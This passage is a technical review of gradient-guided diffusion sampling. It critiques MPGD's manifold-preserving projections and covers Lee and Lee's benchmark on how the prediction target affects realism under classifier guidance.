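The third part is the usual DDIM step with an edited estimate. The experiments use a variant that replaces some of the predicted noise with fresh noise. In both versions, the gradient stops at $\hat{x}_0$, so the diffusion model needs no backward pass. This saves time, and it saves memory because the model's intermediate results don't have to be stored.

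The chain rule shows what this leaves out. Differentiating the formula for the clean-image estimate gives

$$\nabla_{x_t} r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(I - \sigma_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat{x}_0} r .$$

The shortcut keeps the identity matrix $I$ and drops the second term. He et al. prove that if the reward gradient multiplied by $\partial\epsilon_\theta/\partial x_t$ has length at most $\kappa$, the next sample lies within $\rho\kappa\sigma_t/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ of the one DPS would produce. Here $\rho$ is DPS's strength, and MPGD's strength is rescaled to match. They expect $\kappa$ to be close to zero late in sampling if the gradient is already tangent to the manifold.

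The bound is much less reassuring for an adversarial gradient. On a flat manifold with an exact denoiser, any movement of $x_t$ normal to the manifold appears in full in the predicted noise, so the dropped term is exactly what would have cancelled the normal part of the gradient. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the real images lie on the horizontal axis and the reward gradient is $(1, 5)$, a step of 0.1 with the Jacobian moves the sample by $(0.1, 0)$, while the shortcut moves the clean-image estimate by $(0.1, 0.5)$.

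Later denoising can repair some of this. An exact denoiser would shrink the vertical displacement of 0.5 along with the rest of the noise. After a push in the last few steps, too few steps remain for this, and at the final step the edited estimate is the finished image. The shortcut therefore needs another way to remove the normal part, at least towards the end.

### Two projections and a latent version

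An autoencoder compresses an image into a small code, so it learns to reproduce the variation found in its training images and loses much of the rest. MPGD uses this in two ways. Let $E$ be the encoder and $D$ the decoder.

MPGD-AE scores the reconstructed image instead of the estimate, and differentiates through the whole round trip:

$$\hat{x}_0' = \hat{x}_0 + \rho\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\, r\big(D(E(\hat{x}_0))\big).$$

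As with the denoiser, the gradient excludes whatever the autoencoder discards, such as a faint speckle. The method uses the reconstruction only for scoring, so the sample keeps its own fine detail.

MPGD-Z moves the code:

$$z = E(\hat{x}_0), \qquad z' = z + \rho\,\nabla_z\, r(D(z)), \qquad \hat{x}_0' = D(z').$$

To first order, the decoded picture changes by $\rho\,J_D J_D^{\top}\nabla r$, where $J_D$ is the decoder's Jacobian and $\nabla r$ is the reward's gradient with respect to the decoded pixels. The columns of $J_D$ are the directions in which the decoder can alter the picture, so the change is a combination of those directions. But $J_D$ appears twice in the product, so the decoder's stretching is squared. If one latent direction changes the pixels ten times as much as another, the same reward slope moves the picture a hundred times as far along it.

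Real autoencoders lose detail, so without a correction MPGD-Z would slightly damage the estimate at every projected step. He and colleagues therefore add back the reconstruction error, $\hat{x}_0 - D(z)$, after the update. This keeps the detail, but also any artifact in $\hat{x}_0$ that the autoencoder could not represent. The guidance step cannot easily add such artifacts, but it does not remove existing ones.

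A latent diffusion model needs no extra projection because it already generates latent codes. MPGD-LDM decodes the clean latent estimate, computes the reward, and backpropagates only through the decoder. It then adds the gradient to the latent estimate and restores the noise.

For pixel models, He and colleagues used a VQGAN, an autoencoder trained to give sharp reconstructions. Noise time runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a finished image, and to save time they applied the projection only between 0.5 and 0.3. They used guidance without projection in the other four fifths of the process. Projection would also be less reliable early on, because the early clean-image estimates are blurry, unlike the images autoencoders are trained on.

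To test the projection, He and colleagues measured the inner product between the guidance gradient and the direction in which the diffusion model would move the sample, after scaling both to length one. Late in sampling, the diffusion model's direction is roughly normal to the manifold, so a large inner product indicates that the guidance is pushing the sample off the manifold. DPS deviated strongly at the beginning of sampling, and MPGD without projection deviated moderately at the end. Applying the VQGAN from the halfway point brought the inner product close to zero.

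This check covers only one normal direction out of nearly 200,000. Two random directions in a space of 196,608 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.002, so even a random gradient would pass. A large value is evidence of drift, but a small one gives little information about adversarial changes in other directions.

### The theorems and their assumptions

The first theorem concerns the shortcut. It assumes that the data manifold is a flat subspace, that the reward gradient at $\hat{x}_0$ is tangent to it, and that the diffusion model is optimal. Under these assumptions, $x_{t-1}$ lies, with high probability, close to the shell of correctly noised images for its step. This is because a tangent step on a flat subspace ends at another point of the subspace, and adding the right amount of noise there gives a valid noisy image.

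"Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion" defines an optimal model as one that recovers exactly the added noise. No real denoiser can do this, since many combinations of clean image and noise produce the same noisy image. On a flat manifold, the conclusion holds without this assumption, because the distance from the subspace depends only on the normal part of the noise, which a perfectly trained denoiser does recover.

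A larger problem is that the theorem's manifold is a flat subspace that extends forever, and the result holds for any step size. A tangent step long enough to push every pixel far beyond the range of real photographs would still count as staying on the manifold. On a curved manifold, a long tangent step leaves the surface.

The second theorem says that the MPGD-AE gradient is tangent if the autoencoder is perfect. A perfect autoencoder reproduces every real image without error, its decoder can reach every point of the manifold, and encoding a decoded image returns the original code. By the chain rule, the gradient is

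$$\nabla_{x_0}\, r\big(D(E(x_0))\big) = J_E^{\top} J_D^{\top}\,\nabla r ,$$

with $J_E$ for the encoder's Jacobian. The result lies in the range of $J_E^{\top}$, and the proof argues that this range is the manifold's tangent space because $J_E J_D = I$.

That last inference does not always hold. Suppose the manifold is again the horizontal axis, the decoder maps $z$ to $(z, 0)$, and the encoder computes $x + 3y$. Every real image has $y = 0$, so the round trip is exact, and encoding a decoded point returns $z$. But if the reward rises by 1 per unit along the axis, the gradient through the round trip is $(1, 3)$. The round trip removes the reward's normal slope of 5, but the encoder introduces a normal slope of 3.

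"Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion" assumes that the encoder and decoder are pseudoinverses of each other. If this were strictly true, the encoder would ignore small movements perpendicular to the manifold, and the theorem would hold. But training only on real images does not force an encoder to ignore such movements, just as it does not force a classifier to. MPGD-AE can therefore replace the reward network's adversarial directions with the encoder's. MPGD-Z avoids this particular weakness because it does not differentiate the encoder.

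Two further propositions, for MPGD-Z and MPGD-LDM, also assume the perfect autoencoder. The latent result is the simplest. Every list of $k$ numbers is a valid code, and the decoder maps every valid code to a point on the manifold. Guidance can only produce another list of $k$ numbers, so the final image is on the manifold for any reward. If some codes decode to unnatural images, the guarantee fails, because nothing in the argument rules out guidance reaching those codes.

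### Guiding faces towards a given identity

In the most informative test for reward guidance, He and colleagues had a face model generate people resembling reference photographs. They took 1,000 references from the test set of CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and used 50 sampling steps. The loss was the distance between the generated and reference faces in the feature space of ArcFace, a face-recognition network. The baselines were FreeDoM and LGD-MC, which both backpropagate through the diffusion model. LGD-MC also averages the loss over several random variations of the clean-image estimate.

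| Method | KID | Identity loss | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.0442 | 1.3914 | 3.41 |
| FreeDoM | 0.0452 | 0.5690 | 10.65 |
| LGD-MC | 0.0448 | 0.6783 | 14.64 |
| MPGD, no projection | 0.0473 | 0.5163 | 5.82 |
| MPGD-AE | 0.0467 | 0.5309 | 7.78 |
| MPGD-Z | 0.0445 | 0.5791 | 6.93 |

Without projection, guidance lowered the identity loss by 0.875 and raised KID by 0.0031. MPGD-Z lowered the loss by 0.812 and raised KID by 0.0003, so it kept about 93% of the identity gain and avoided about 90% of the KID increase. MPGD-AE kept more than 98% of the gain but avoided only about a fifth of the increase. The encoder's stray slopes would produce this pattern, though the two variants also differ in other ways.

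FreeDoM, whose gradient passes through the denoiser's Jacobian, had a 6% smaller identity gain than unprojected MPGD and added about two thirds less KID. This is only a rough comparison of the two projections, because FreeDoM and MPGD also differ in other details of sampling. MPGD-Z's clearest advantage over FreeDoM is speed, since MPGD-Z took 35% less time.

The KID differences are too small to support firm conclusions, since even the worst KID is only 7% above the unguided one. The paper gives no error bars, and each value comes from a single set of 1,000 images. From rounding to four decimals alone, the share that MPGD-Z removes could be anywhere from 87% to 94%, and sampling error is probably much larger. KID also depends on which people appear in the images, which guidance is meant to change.

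The identity scores have a different weakness. He and colleagues report the same ArcFace loss that guided the samples, and name no second face-recognition network for evaluation. The scores show that every method optimised its loss, but not how much of the improvement a held-out evaluator or a person would recognise. The unprojected method's extra 7% could come from exploiting ArcFace, in which case MPGD-Z gave up nothing of value, but it could equally be real resemblance.

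The guidance strength is also unclear. The published paper lists 0.015 for all three variants, while the 2023 preprint of *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* lists 0.0015 for the one without projection. Even equal values would not be directly comparable, because MPGD-Z measures its step in the latent space. Weakening the unprojected guidance until its identity loss also reached 0.579 would probably lower its KID too. Without results at several strengths, nobody can tell how much of MPGD-Z's advantage comes from the projection and how much from weaker guidance.

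The preprint also describes a failure that no projection could fix. ArcFace identifies people by the landmarks of cropped, centred faces and is largely insensitive to features such as skin tone, so guidance could do little to match those features to the reference. The generated face can be realistic and have a low loss, yet a person would see that it is not the intended face.

### Image restoration and style

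He and colleagues tested image restoration on 1,000 test images each from FFHQ, a face dataset, and ImageNet. The tasks were enlarging noisy 64×64 images to 256×256 and sharpening noisy, blurred images. On face enlargement, all three pixel variants beat DPS, LGD-MC and the Manifold Constrained Gradient on KID, LPIPS and speed at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and projection visibly improved KID. With few steps, patches of measurement noise sometimes remained on white backgrounds.

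A comparison with DDNM, a solver that needs full knowledge of how the measurement was made, shows that an image can move closer to the manifold while moving away from the photograph it should restore. DDNM left circular patterns and overly smooth areas, whereas MPGD-Z produced more natural detail. But DDNM was closer to the true pixels, with a PSNR of 29.5 decibels at 100 steps against 25.0, and MPGD added more small details that weren't in the original.

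He and colleagues tested the latent version on Stable Diffusion, where each image had to match both a text prompt and the style of a reference artwork. Guidance pulled the image towards that style using a loss that compared correlations between features in one layer of CLIP's image encoder. The test used 1,000 random pairs of prompt and artwork, with 100 sampling steps.

| Method | Style distance (lower is better) | CLIP score for the prompt | Seconds per image | Memory |
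|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 761.0 | 31.61 | 13.89 | 10.80 GB |
| FreeDoM | 498.8 | 30.14 | 26.50 | 17.30 GB |
| LGD-MC | 404.0 | 21.16 | 37.43 | 31.65 GB |
| MPGD-LDM | 441.0 | 26.61 | 19.83 | 15.53 GB |

MPGD-LDM was the fastest guided method and the only one that fitted on a 16 GB graphics card. "Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion" describes the method's balance between style and prompt as a sweet spot, but whether it is one depends on the user's priorities. MPGD-LDM reduced the style distance by 22% more than FreeDoM did, but lowered the CLIP score by more than three times as much. It also used a higher classifier-free guidance scale, 7.5 compared with 5.0 for the others. At 5.0, its style distance was 459.8 and its CLIP score was 27.08, so the comparison is much the same.

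Neither score measures realism, so the experiment does not test whether the latent version keeps images on the manifold. Both scores also rely on CLIP, but a small user study with 100 images per method provides some independent evidence. People preferred MPGD-LDM's style in 47% of comparisons and FreeDoM's in 45%, although MPGD-LDM's measured style distance was 12% lower. They preferred FreeDoM's match to the prompt by 66% to 32%.

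Participants therefore did not notice most of the extra style score. This could be mild reward hacking, or the style distance could be a crude measure in this range. On overall preference, MPGD-LDM beat FreeDoM by 49% to 45% and LGD-MC by 53% to 43%. If each pair received one vote, differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

The style loss also failed to capture distinctions that people see at once. In one example from the preprint, the reference was a realistic painting but the generated image looked like a photograph, perhaps because the loss could not distinguish the two. When the reference was a monochrome line drawing, the model reproduced some of the colour scheme but not the drawing style.

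### What a decoder can still produce

How much MPGD gains from its autoencoder depends on how closely the decoder's possible outputs match the set of real images. Dimension counts suggest that the match is loose. An autoencoder that shrinks a 256×256 image to a 32×32 grid uses at least 1,024 numbers, while the estimates cited earlier give ImageNet no more than about 43 dimensions. Projecting onto the decoder's output removes more than 99% of the normal directions. But if the reward is equally steep in all the remaining directions, and the decoder stretches them equally, about 96% of the first-order gain in reward still comes from moving off the manifold.

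Autoencoders need this extra capacity because they have to reproduce sharp edges, grain and texture in every possible position. As a result, the decoder can usually also draw realistic texture where it doesn't belong. The decoder is trained only on the codes of real images, so its output for other codes is as unconstrained as a classifier's response to static. The reward's gradient leads towards any of these other codes that score well.

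Researchers ran into this problem when they began using latent diffusion to solve inverse problems. In *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Provably via Posterior Sampling with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rout, Raoof and colleagues (2023) first tried extending DPS in the obvious way, by decoding the clean latent estimate and following the gradient of the measurement error back through the decoder. They report that this does not work. Many different latents fit the same measurement, and the gradient may pull towards any of them while the diffusion model pulls towards another.

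Their remedy begins with a penalty on latents that change when decoded and re-encoded:

$$\big\lVert \hat{z}_0 - E(D(\hat{z}_0)) \big\rVert^2 .$$

Decoding a real image's latent and re-encoding the result should give almost the same latent, while an unusual latent often changes into something else. MPGD's theorems assume a perfect autoencoder, for which a penalty on this change would be zero for every latent and its gradient would have no effect. The full method, PSLD, inserts the known pixels before re-encoding so that the restored region joins the rest of the image without a visible seam.

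Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measurement-Consistent Langevin Corrector for Stabilizing Latent Diffusion Inverse Problem Solvers* that methods such as MPGD assume a flat manifold, and that even if real images formed a flat sheet in pixel space, their latents would not, because the decoder is highly nonlinear. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) observes that, for the same reason, a measurement that is linear in the pixels is not linear in the latent.

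Their alternative ignores the geometry and asks whether a noisy latent is typical of its sampling step. After each guidance update they add a correction:

$$z_t \;\leftarrow\; z_t + \eta\,P\,s_\theta(z_t,t) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,P\epsilon .$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which latents become more probable, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The matrix $P$ removes the component along the guidance gradient, so the correction leaves the guiding loss unchanged to first order.

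On blurred photographs of faces in motion, this lowered the FID of latent DPS from 118.8 to 82.9 and raised its accuracy from 26.5 to 27.5 decibels. PSLD's FID fell from 106.3 to 74.6. Every image in both comparisons came from the same kind of decoder, so being a possible decoder output did not guarantee realism. Realism also depended heavily on how typical the latent was. Projecting the gradient with DiffStateGrad, the singular-value method of the previous section, lowered latent DPS's FID only to 118.7.

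The correction made a third solver, LatentDAPS, slightly worse on the same faces, from 160.5 to 165.2, and made PSLD worse at enlarging ImageNet photographs, from 88.9 to 95.0. These experiments also use measurement losses, so there is no learned reward to exploit. They show that a decoder can turn unusual latents into unnatural images, but not how often a reward's gradient would lead to adversarial latents.

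In a small MPGD experiment with a learned reward, He and colleagues used MPGD-AE with CLIP to guide the face model towards the prompt "a headshot of a person wearing red lipstick". At some sampling steps, they repeated the guidance update several times, adding noise back between repetitions. With 7 and 15 repetitions, unnatural artifacts began to appear in the background. They suspect that repeating the update indefinitely would take samples far from the data distribution. The projection slows this movement but does not limit how far samples can go.

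Reconstruction error is a problem even without a difficult reward. *Dreamguider* (2024) describes another method that avoids backpropagating through the diffusion model. It reports that the method cannot be applied directly to linear inverse problems with latent models because the autoencoder does not reproduce images exactly. Repeatedly adding noise and denoising again might compensate, but it would take much longer.

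### Steering away from unsafe images

*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar, 2025) uses the latent version of MPGD to guide Stable Diffusion away from violent or sexual images. The harmfulness score is the CLIP similarity between the decoded clean-image estimate and a phrase such as "violence and nudity". Each guidance step moves the latent estimate to lower the logarithm of this score.

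The sampler applies guidance only when the similarity is at least 0.23. Below that threshold, the classifier had few relevant training examples and its gradient may be noise, so the sampler takes an ordinary step. Unlike a projection, this method handles unreliable gradients by not using them where the image already seems safe.

The test used about 16,000 images per method, generated from prompts likely to produce violence, harassment or sexual content. Two detectors that had not been used for guidance then checked the images. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, while Q16 covers inappropriate content more broadly. Q16 is less independent of the guidance because it also builds on CLIP, though on a different version. ESD, the comparison method, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to erase a concept.

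| Method | NudeNet detections | Q16 detections | Change in aesthetic score, risky prompts | Change in aesthetic score, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 15.9% | 30.8% | | |
| Guided away from one phrase | 8.5% | 26.6% | −0.34 | −0.01 |
| Guided away from four concepts | 5.3% | 27.9% | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| Guided away from the concepts in Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 6.6% | 35.9% | −0.39 | −0.13 |
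| ESD | 4.0% | 26.3% | −0.02 | −0.14 |

Guidance away from four concepts cut nudity by two thirds, as measured by a detector that it had not optimised, so a large part of the effect was real. The filter-based variant also reduced nudity, but it raised the share of images that Q16 flagged. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suggest that the filter's concepts cover only sexual content, and that the resulting loss of image quality may have made some pictures more disturbing.

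All the guided variants lost aesthetic quality on the risky prompts, where the threshold triggered guidance most often. Some of that loss may come from the aesthetic predictor, which possibly favours explicit images. The loss was small on ordinary captions, but the threshold could explain that without manifold preservation, since it triggered guidance less often there. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues cite MPGD's guarantee as a critical advantage, but they did not run the same guidance with a gradient through the diffusion model. Their results therefore support guidance with an external classifier more than they support manifold preservation.

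## Measuring realism against reward: guiding ImageNet models towards bird species

The face experiments with MPGD ran each method at one guidance strength and used ArcFace for both guidance and evaluation. Lee and Lee built a benchmark that instead varies the guidance strength and evaluates the images with a separate classifier. They used it to test the remedy of starting from a diffusion model that predicts the clean image instead of the noise, which leaves the reward and the guidance step unchanged.

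### Three things a network can predict

The diffusion models described so far predict the noise in an image. A network can also predict the clean image directly, or the velocity, which is the clean image minus the noise. Lee and Lee write the noisy image as

$$z_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon,$$

where time runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image, the reverse of the earlier formulas. Guidance needs the clean-image estimate whatever the network predicts. Rearranging the equation gives

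$$\hat{x} = \frac{z_t-(1-t)\,\epsilon_\theta}{t}, \qquad \hat{x} = z_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta, \qquad \hat{x} = x_\theta$$

for noise, velocity and clean-image prediction respectively. The true image $x$ obeys the same formulas with the true noise or velocity in place of the network's prediction. Subtracting one version from the other cancels $z_t$ and leaves only the network's error. For noise prediction,

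$$\hat{x} - x = \frac{1-t}{t}\,(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta),$$

and for velocity prediction, $\hat{x} - x = (1-t)(v_\theta - v)$. A clean-image network's error passes into the estimate unchanged.

| The network predicts | Its error is multiplied by | At $t = 0.02$ | At $t = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | $(1-t)/t$ | 49 | 1 |
| Velocity | $1-t$ | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Clean image | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Noise prediction therefore multiplies the network's error most in the early steps, when guidance has to set the content of the picture. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a noise network is wrong by 0.01 per pixel at $t = 0.02$, the clean-image estimate is wrong by 0.49 per pixel, about a quarter of the full range.

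The factors alone do not favour clean-image prediction, since velocity prediction has the smaller factor at every step. They can also overstate the error of noise prediction, because noise is easy to predict when an image is almost all noise. A network that simply returned $z_t/(1-t)$ would be wrong by $t\,x/(1-t)$, and multiplying by the factor turns this into an error of $x$, which is large but finite. The estimate diverges only if the network's error does not shrink as $t$ approaches 0. Lee and Lee state this condition and cite evidence that the error of real networks does not shrink. Even then, the error accumulates slowly during sampling. If all three networks have the same constant error and sampling starts at $t = 0.01$, their formulas give accumulated errors of 3.6 units for noise prediction, 1.0 for clean-image prediction and 0.5 for velocity prediction.

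The case for clean-image prediction thus depends on the network's own error being smaller. Noise varies in all 196,608 directions of a 256×256 image, whereas clean images vary in a few dozen. Lee and Lee assume that the error grows with the square root of the number of directions that the network has to resolve, which would make it 68 to 87 times larger for noise than for clean images. Jin and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Diffusion Model Predictions Through Dimensionality*, reach a similar preference for a network with a single linear layer. They consider every target of the form $kx - (1-k)\epsilon$, and for data with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$ they find that the best choice is

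$$k^* = \frac{D}{D+d}.$$

When the data fill the space, $k^*$ is one half, which is velocity prediction up to scale. ImageNet data have about 43 dimensions, so $k^*$ is 0.9998, which is almost pure clean-image prediction.

A prediction target can be slightly worse than the best and still work well. In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) trained the same transformer on ImageNet to predict clean images, velocity or noise. At 256×256 pixels, the FIDs were 8.6, 96.5 and 372.4 respectively, while at 64×64 all three were between 3.5 and 3.6. Each image patch the transformer processed held 768 numbers at the higher resolution, equal to the network's internal width, and 48 at the lower one. Li and He conclude that a narrow network cannot carry all the noise through to its output, but can discard the noise and still predict the image. Whether a target works therefore also depends on the architecture.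 ADM-G, an older convolutional model, predicts noise directly in pixels and reaches an FID of 4.6.

The same caution applies to the reward's gradient. Lee and Lee prove an upper bound on the gradient's length that grows as $1/t$ for networks that predict noise, but not for the other two kinds. However, the bound adds the sizes of two terms that largely cancel in a well-trained network. Perfectly trained networks of all three kinds would give the same clean-image estimate, Jacobian and guidance, so any real difference comes from imperfect training.

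### A controlled test with two crossed lines

Lee and Lee trained small networks on artificial data so that they could vary only the prediction target. The data points lie along two crossing lines in a plane, with slight random scatter, and a fixed random matrix places the plane in a space of up to 512 dimensions. They then used a classifier's gradient to guide 10,000 samples from each network towards one of the lines. They counted a sample as on the manifold if it fell within the distance from that line that covers 95% of real points.

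| Dimensions of the space | Noise prediction | Velocity prediction | Clean-image prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| 8 | 76.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 58.5% | 91.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 9.1% | 43.7% | 72.4% |
| 512 | 0.5% | 21.5% | 93.3% |

Real points would score 95% by construction, so the clean-image network nearly matches them in 512 dimensions. Replacing the lines with two half-circles gave the same ranking, with 85.8% for clean-image prediction, 11.2% for velocity prediction and 0% for noise prediction.

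The velocity network is also a clear example of reward hacking. In 512 dimensions, the classifier assigned 87.3% of the network's samples to the target line, but only 21.5% lay on the manifold. At least 65.8% of the samples were therefore off the manifold but still assigned to the target line.

It is less clear how much of the collapse comes from guidance. Li and He ran a similar test without guidance, placing two-dimensional data in 512 dimensions and using a network with the same internal width of 256, and noise and velocity prediction already failed. The two-dimensional row is better evidence about guidance, because a network of that width has ample capacity for two numbers, yet noise prediction still lost a third of its samples while clean-image prediction lost none.

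The measurement also ignores displacement in the other 510 directions, because Lee and Lee project each sample back onto the plane before measuring its distance from the line. The true share of samples near the manifold could therefore be lower than 93.3%. They ran each setting once, and the clean-image network's drop to 72.4% in 128 dimensions suggests results vary from run to run.

### The bird benchmark

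For the test on real images, Lee and Lee divide 30 ImageNet bird classes, such as hummingbird, into 143 species, such as the ruby-throated hummingbird. Classifier-free guidance steers the model towards the parent class, which it was trained on. The gradient of a species classifier, an EfficientNet-B2, then steers it towards the species, using the same step as DPS. Accuracy is the share of images that a different classifier assigns to the requested species.

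They tested each model at five to ten guidance strengths. At each strength, they generated 64 images per species, or 9,152 in total, using about 100 network evaluations per image. Plotting realism against accuracy for all the strengths gives a curve. The useful settings are on its Pareto frontier, where no other setting does better on both measures.

The task is hard, and no guided model scored above 30%. The unguided models scored about 14%, while a generator that drew a random listed species from the correct parent class would score 21% with a perfect classifier as judge. Most guided images therefore missed the requested species, according to the judging classifier, so it matters how they failed. A realistic picture of the wrong bird is a graceful failure. Lee and Lee call it a catastrophic failure when guidance leaves a collapsed or distorted image.

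Accuracy does not distinguish the two kinds of failure, and it can be high even when guidance has damaged the images. A classifier assigns every input to some species, even a smear of plumage-like texture, and guidance changes images to raise the classifier's score. Choosing the guidance strength that maximises accuracy may therefore select unrealistic images that are classified as the target species. This can happen even when a separate classifier measures accuracy, if it shares the guiding classifier's errors.

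The usual FID penalises successful guidance because its reference is all of ImageNet. Lee and Lee call it Parent FID and add Child FID, which uses about 90,000 bird photographs as its reference. The images are moving towards real birds if Parent FID rises while Child FID falls, and getting worse if both rise.

Child FID compares all 9,152 generated images at once with photographs of 525 species, rather than comparing each species with its own photographs. Swapping every goldfinch image with a swan image would not change the score, so accuracy is needed to check whether the images show the right birds. The reference photographs also include 382 species that nobody requested, so even perfect images could not bring the score to zero. The photographs are cropped so that the bird fills at least half of the frame, which means guidance could lower Child FID by enlarging the bird.

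Earlier studies rarely made either check. Of the 17 method papers that Lee and Lee surveyed, only two reported precision and recall, the measures they regard as sensitive to the manifold. Both papers' methods modify the model's attention layers instead of following a reward gradient, so none of the surveyed gradient-based methods had such a measure. Their tables list four papers that systematically swept guidance strength, although the text gives the number as four in one place and three in another. Some methods also used far more computation than their baselines, up to 16 times as much in one case, which makes it hard to attribute an improvement to the method.

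### Results at equal accuracy

The main comparison involves four models. DiT and SiT share an architecture and work on latents, but DiT predicts noise and SiT predicts velocity. JiT-H and PixelFlow work on pixels. JiT-H, the largest of the three tested sizes of Li and He's transformer, predicts clean images, while PixelFlow predicts velocity.

| Model | Predicts | Child FID, unguided | Child FID at about 26.6% accuracy | Parent FID at the same point | Highest accuracy |
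|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Noise | 42.8 | 38.1 | 6.7 | 29.6% |
| SiT | Velocity | 41.6 | 34.7 | 8.2 | 27.6% |
| JiT-H | Clean image | 41.0 | 32.9 | 6.9 | 26.9% |
| PixelFlow | Velocity | 44.1 | Not reached | | 20.5% |

At equal accuracy, DiT and JiT-H have almost the same Parent FID, but JiT-H's images are more than five points closer to real bird photographs. Some of that gap existed before guidance. Guidance improved JiT-H by 8.1 points over its unguided images, SiT by 6.9 and DiT by 4.7, so guidance accounts for about 3.4 points of the gap between JiT-H and DiT.

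The models can't be meaningfully compared at equal guidance strength, because the strength multiplies a gradient in latents for DiT and in pixels for JiT-H. DiT reached 26.7% accuracy at a strength of 0.1, and JiT-H reached 26.6% at a strength of 3. Comparing them at equal accuracy is fairer, but several strengths can give the same accuracy. JiT-H also scored 26.6% at strengths of 4 and 10, and over that range its Parent FID rose from 7.8 to 14.8. Only the full curve shows that JiT-H gains almost no accuracy beyond a strength of 3.

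PixelFlow's results clearly worsened at high guidance strength. Its Child FID improved from 44.1 to 36.2 as the strength rose from 0 to 2, but at a strength of 5 it was 47.7, worse than without guidance. Accuracy, measured by the separate judge, also fell, from a peak of 20.5% at a strength of 0.5 to 18.1%. Testing only a strength of 2 would have made the guidance look successful.

Lee and Lee contrast this reversal with JiT-H, whose Child FID they say fell throughout. Their full results also show a small reversal for JiT-H, from 30.6 at a strength of 8 to 31.4 at 10, and another for SiT. Of the four models, only DiT had a Child FID that never rose, though its sweep may have stopped too early. If falling Child FID indicates success, DiT's strong guidance was still working. Lee and Lee doubt this because between strengths of 0.1 and 0.5, accuracy rose by only 2.9 points and Child FID improved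 by 1.5, while Parent FID more than doubled.

Sample images give some support to that doubt. Under strong guidance, DiT repeated similar poses and framing against uniform dark backgrounds, especially for black swans and painted buntings. JiT-H lost fine detail and showed flat, poster-like colours, but kept varied poses and settings. It therefore degraded more gracefully than DiT, but its highest accuracy was almost three points lower.

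### What else differs between the models

Lee and Lee acknowledge that no single comparison isolates the effect of the prediction target. DiT and SiT come closest because they share the same architecture, size, training data and autoencoder, but they use different samplers. Comparing them supports velocity prediction over noise prediction. The evidence that clean-image prediction is even better comes from comparing JiT with models that also differ from it in other ways. For example, PixelFlow generates images in four stages, while JiT uses one.

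They reply that these differences follow from the prediction target, because noise prediction cannot work in pixels with JiT's architecture. That explains why they could not run the ideal experiment, but the confound remains. The bird sweep also omits ADM-G, which could have provided a test of noise prediction in pixels.

Model size is a less likely explanation. JiT-B, with 131 million parameters, reached a Child FID of 31.3, while DiT, with more than five times as many, reached 36.7 at best. JiT-H also had the best Child FID curve on 34 butterfly species, and on birds with two other gradient-based guidance methods.

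Whether a model works in pixels or latents also appears to matter. Lee and Lee used the same models to sharpen blurred photographs and measured LPIPS on 100 images. The best scores were 0.23 for JiT-H, 0.25 for PixelFlow, 0.34 for SiT and 0.38 for DiT. PixelFlow and SiT both predict velocity, but PixelFlow, which works in pixels, scores much closer to JiT-H than to SiT. On birds, SiT does better than PixelFlow, so the effect of working in pixels or latents depends on the task. All these results use 256×256 images and a single random seed.

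### Style transfer at equal style

In a second task, Lee and Lee guided images of 100 ImageNet classes towards four painting styles, with 400 images per setting. The loss compared CLIP feature correlations, as in MPGD's style test. They measured style distance with a different version of CLIP and used an unrelated classifier to check whether the original object was still recognisable.

At the highest guidance strength, DiT's share of recognisable objects fell from 89% to 1.5%, while its style distance improved from 5.85 to 5.30. That improvement had no practical value, because the pictures showed almost nothing identifiable.

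Lee and Lee also report that JiT-H keeps its content over a wider range of strengths than SiT. At a strength of 10, 80% of JiT-H's objects were recognisable, compared with 38% of SiT's. But SiT had also moved much further towards the style, with a distance of 5.25 compared with 5.48 for JiT-H. The result is different when the models are compared at settings with similar style distances.

| Model | Predicts | Strength | Style distance | Recognisable objects |
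|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | Velocity | 4 | 5.316 | 71.3% |
| PixelFlow | Velocity | 2 | 5.344 | 65.5% |
| JiT-H | Clean image | 25 | 5.345 | 63.5% |
| DiT | Noise | 10 | 5.296 | 1.5% |

At this level of style, clean-image prediction has no advantage over velocity prediction, and SiT is slightly ahead on both measures. Noise prediction is far behind, but DiT was not tested at strengths between 1 and 10, so where it collapses is unknown. At a strength of 1, DiT was close to JiT-H, with 78.5% of objects recognisable and a style distance of 5.51, compared with 80% and 5.48 for JiT-H. JiT-H's wide usable range makes the strength easier to tune, but does not necessarily give a better picture for the same amount of style.

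### Precision, recall and the limits of the measures

Lee and Lee calculated precision and recall on the birds with features from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. DiT had the highest precision of any model, 0.24 at its lowest nonzero guidance strength, and its recall never exceeded about 0.49. JiT-H's precision was below 0.2, but its recall reached 0.59. Lee and Lee interpret high precision with low recall as mode collapse, in which a model produces a narrow set of realistic images.

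This is hard to reconcile with the claim that DiT's samples leave the manifold, since precision is meant to measure closeness to real images. The smaller JiT models further complicate the explanation, because JiT-L's recall was 0.49, the same as DiT's, and JiT-B's was only 0.37. JiT-B had lower precision and recall than DiT but a much better Child FID. Recall in this experiment appears to depend on model size at least as much as on the prediction target.

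DiT's recall on the birds fell only slightly, from about 0.49 to 0.45, compared with the collapse that strong classifier-free guidance can cause. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, increased this guidance on DiT for six ImageNet classes. At the highest strength, precision could still be 0.89 when recall had fallen to 0.025. Without this guidance, recall was 0.75 but precision was between 0.4 and 0.65, so either measure alone would have made one of the extremes look good.

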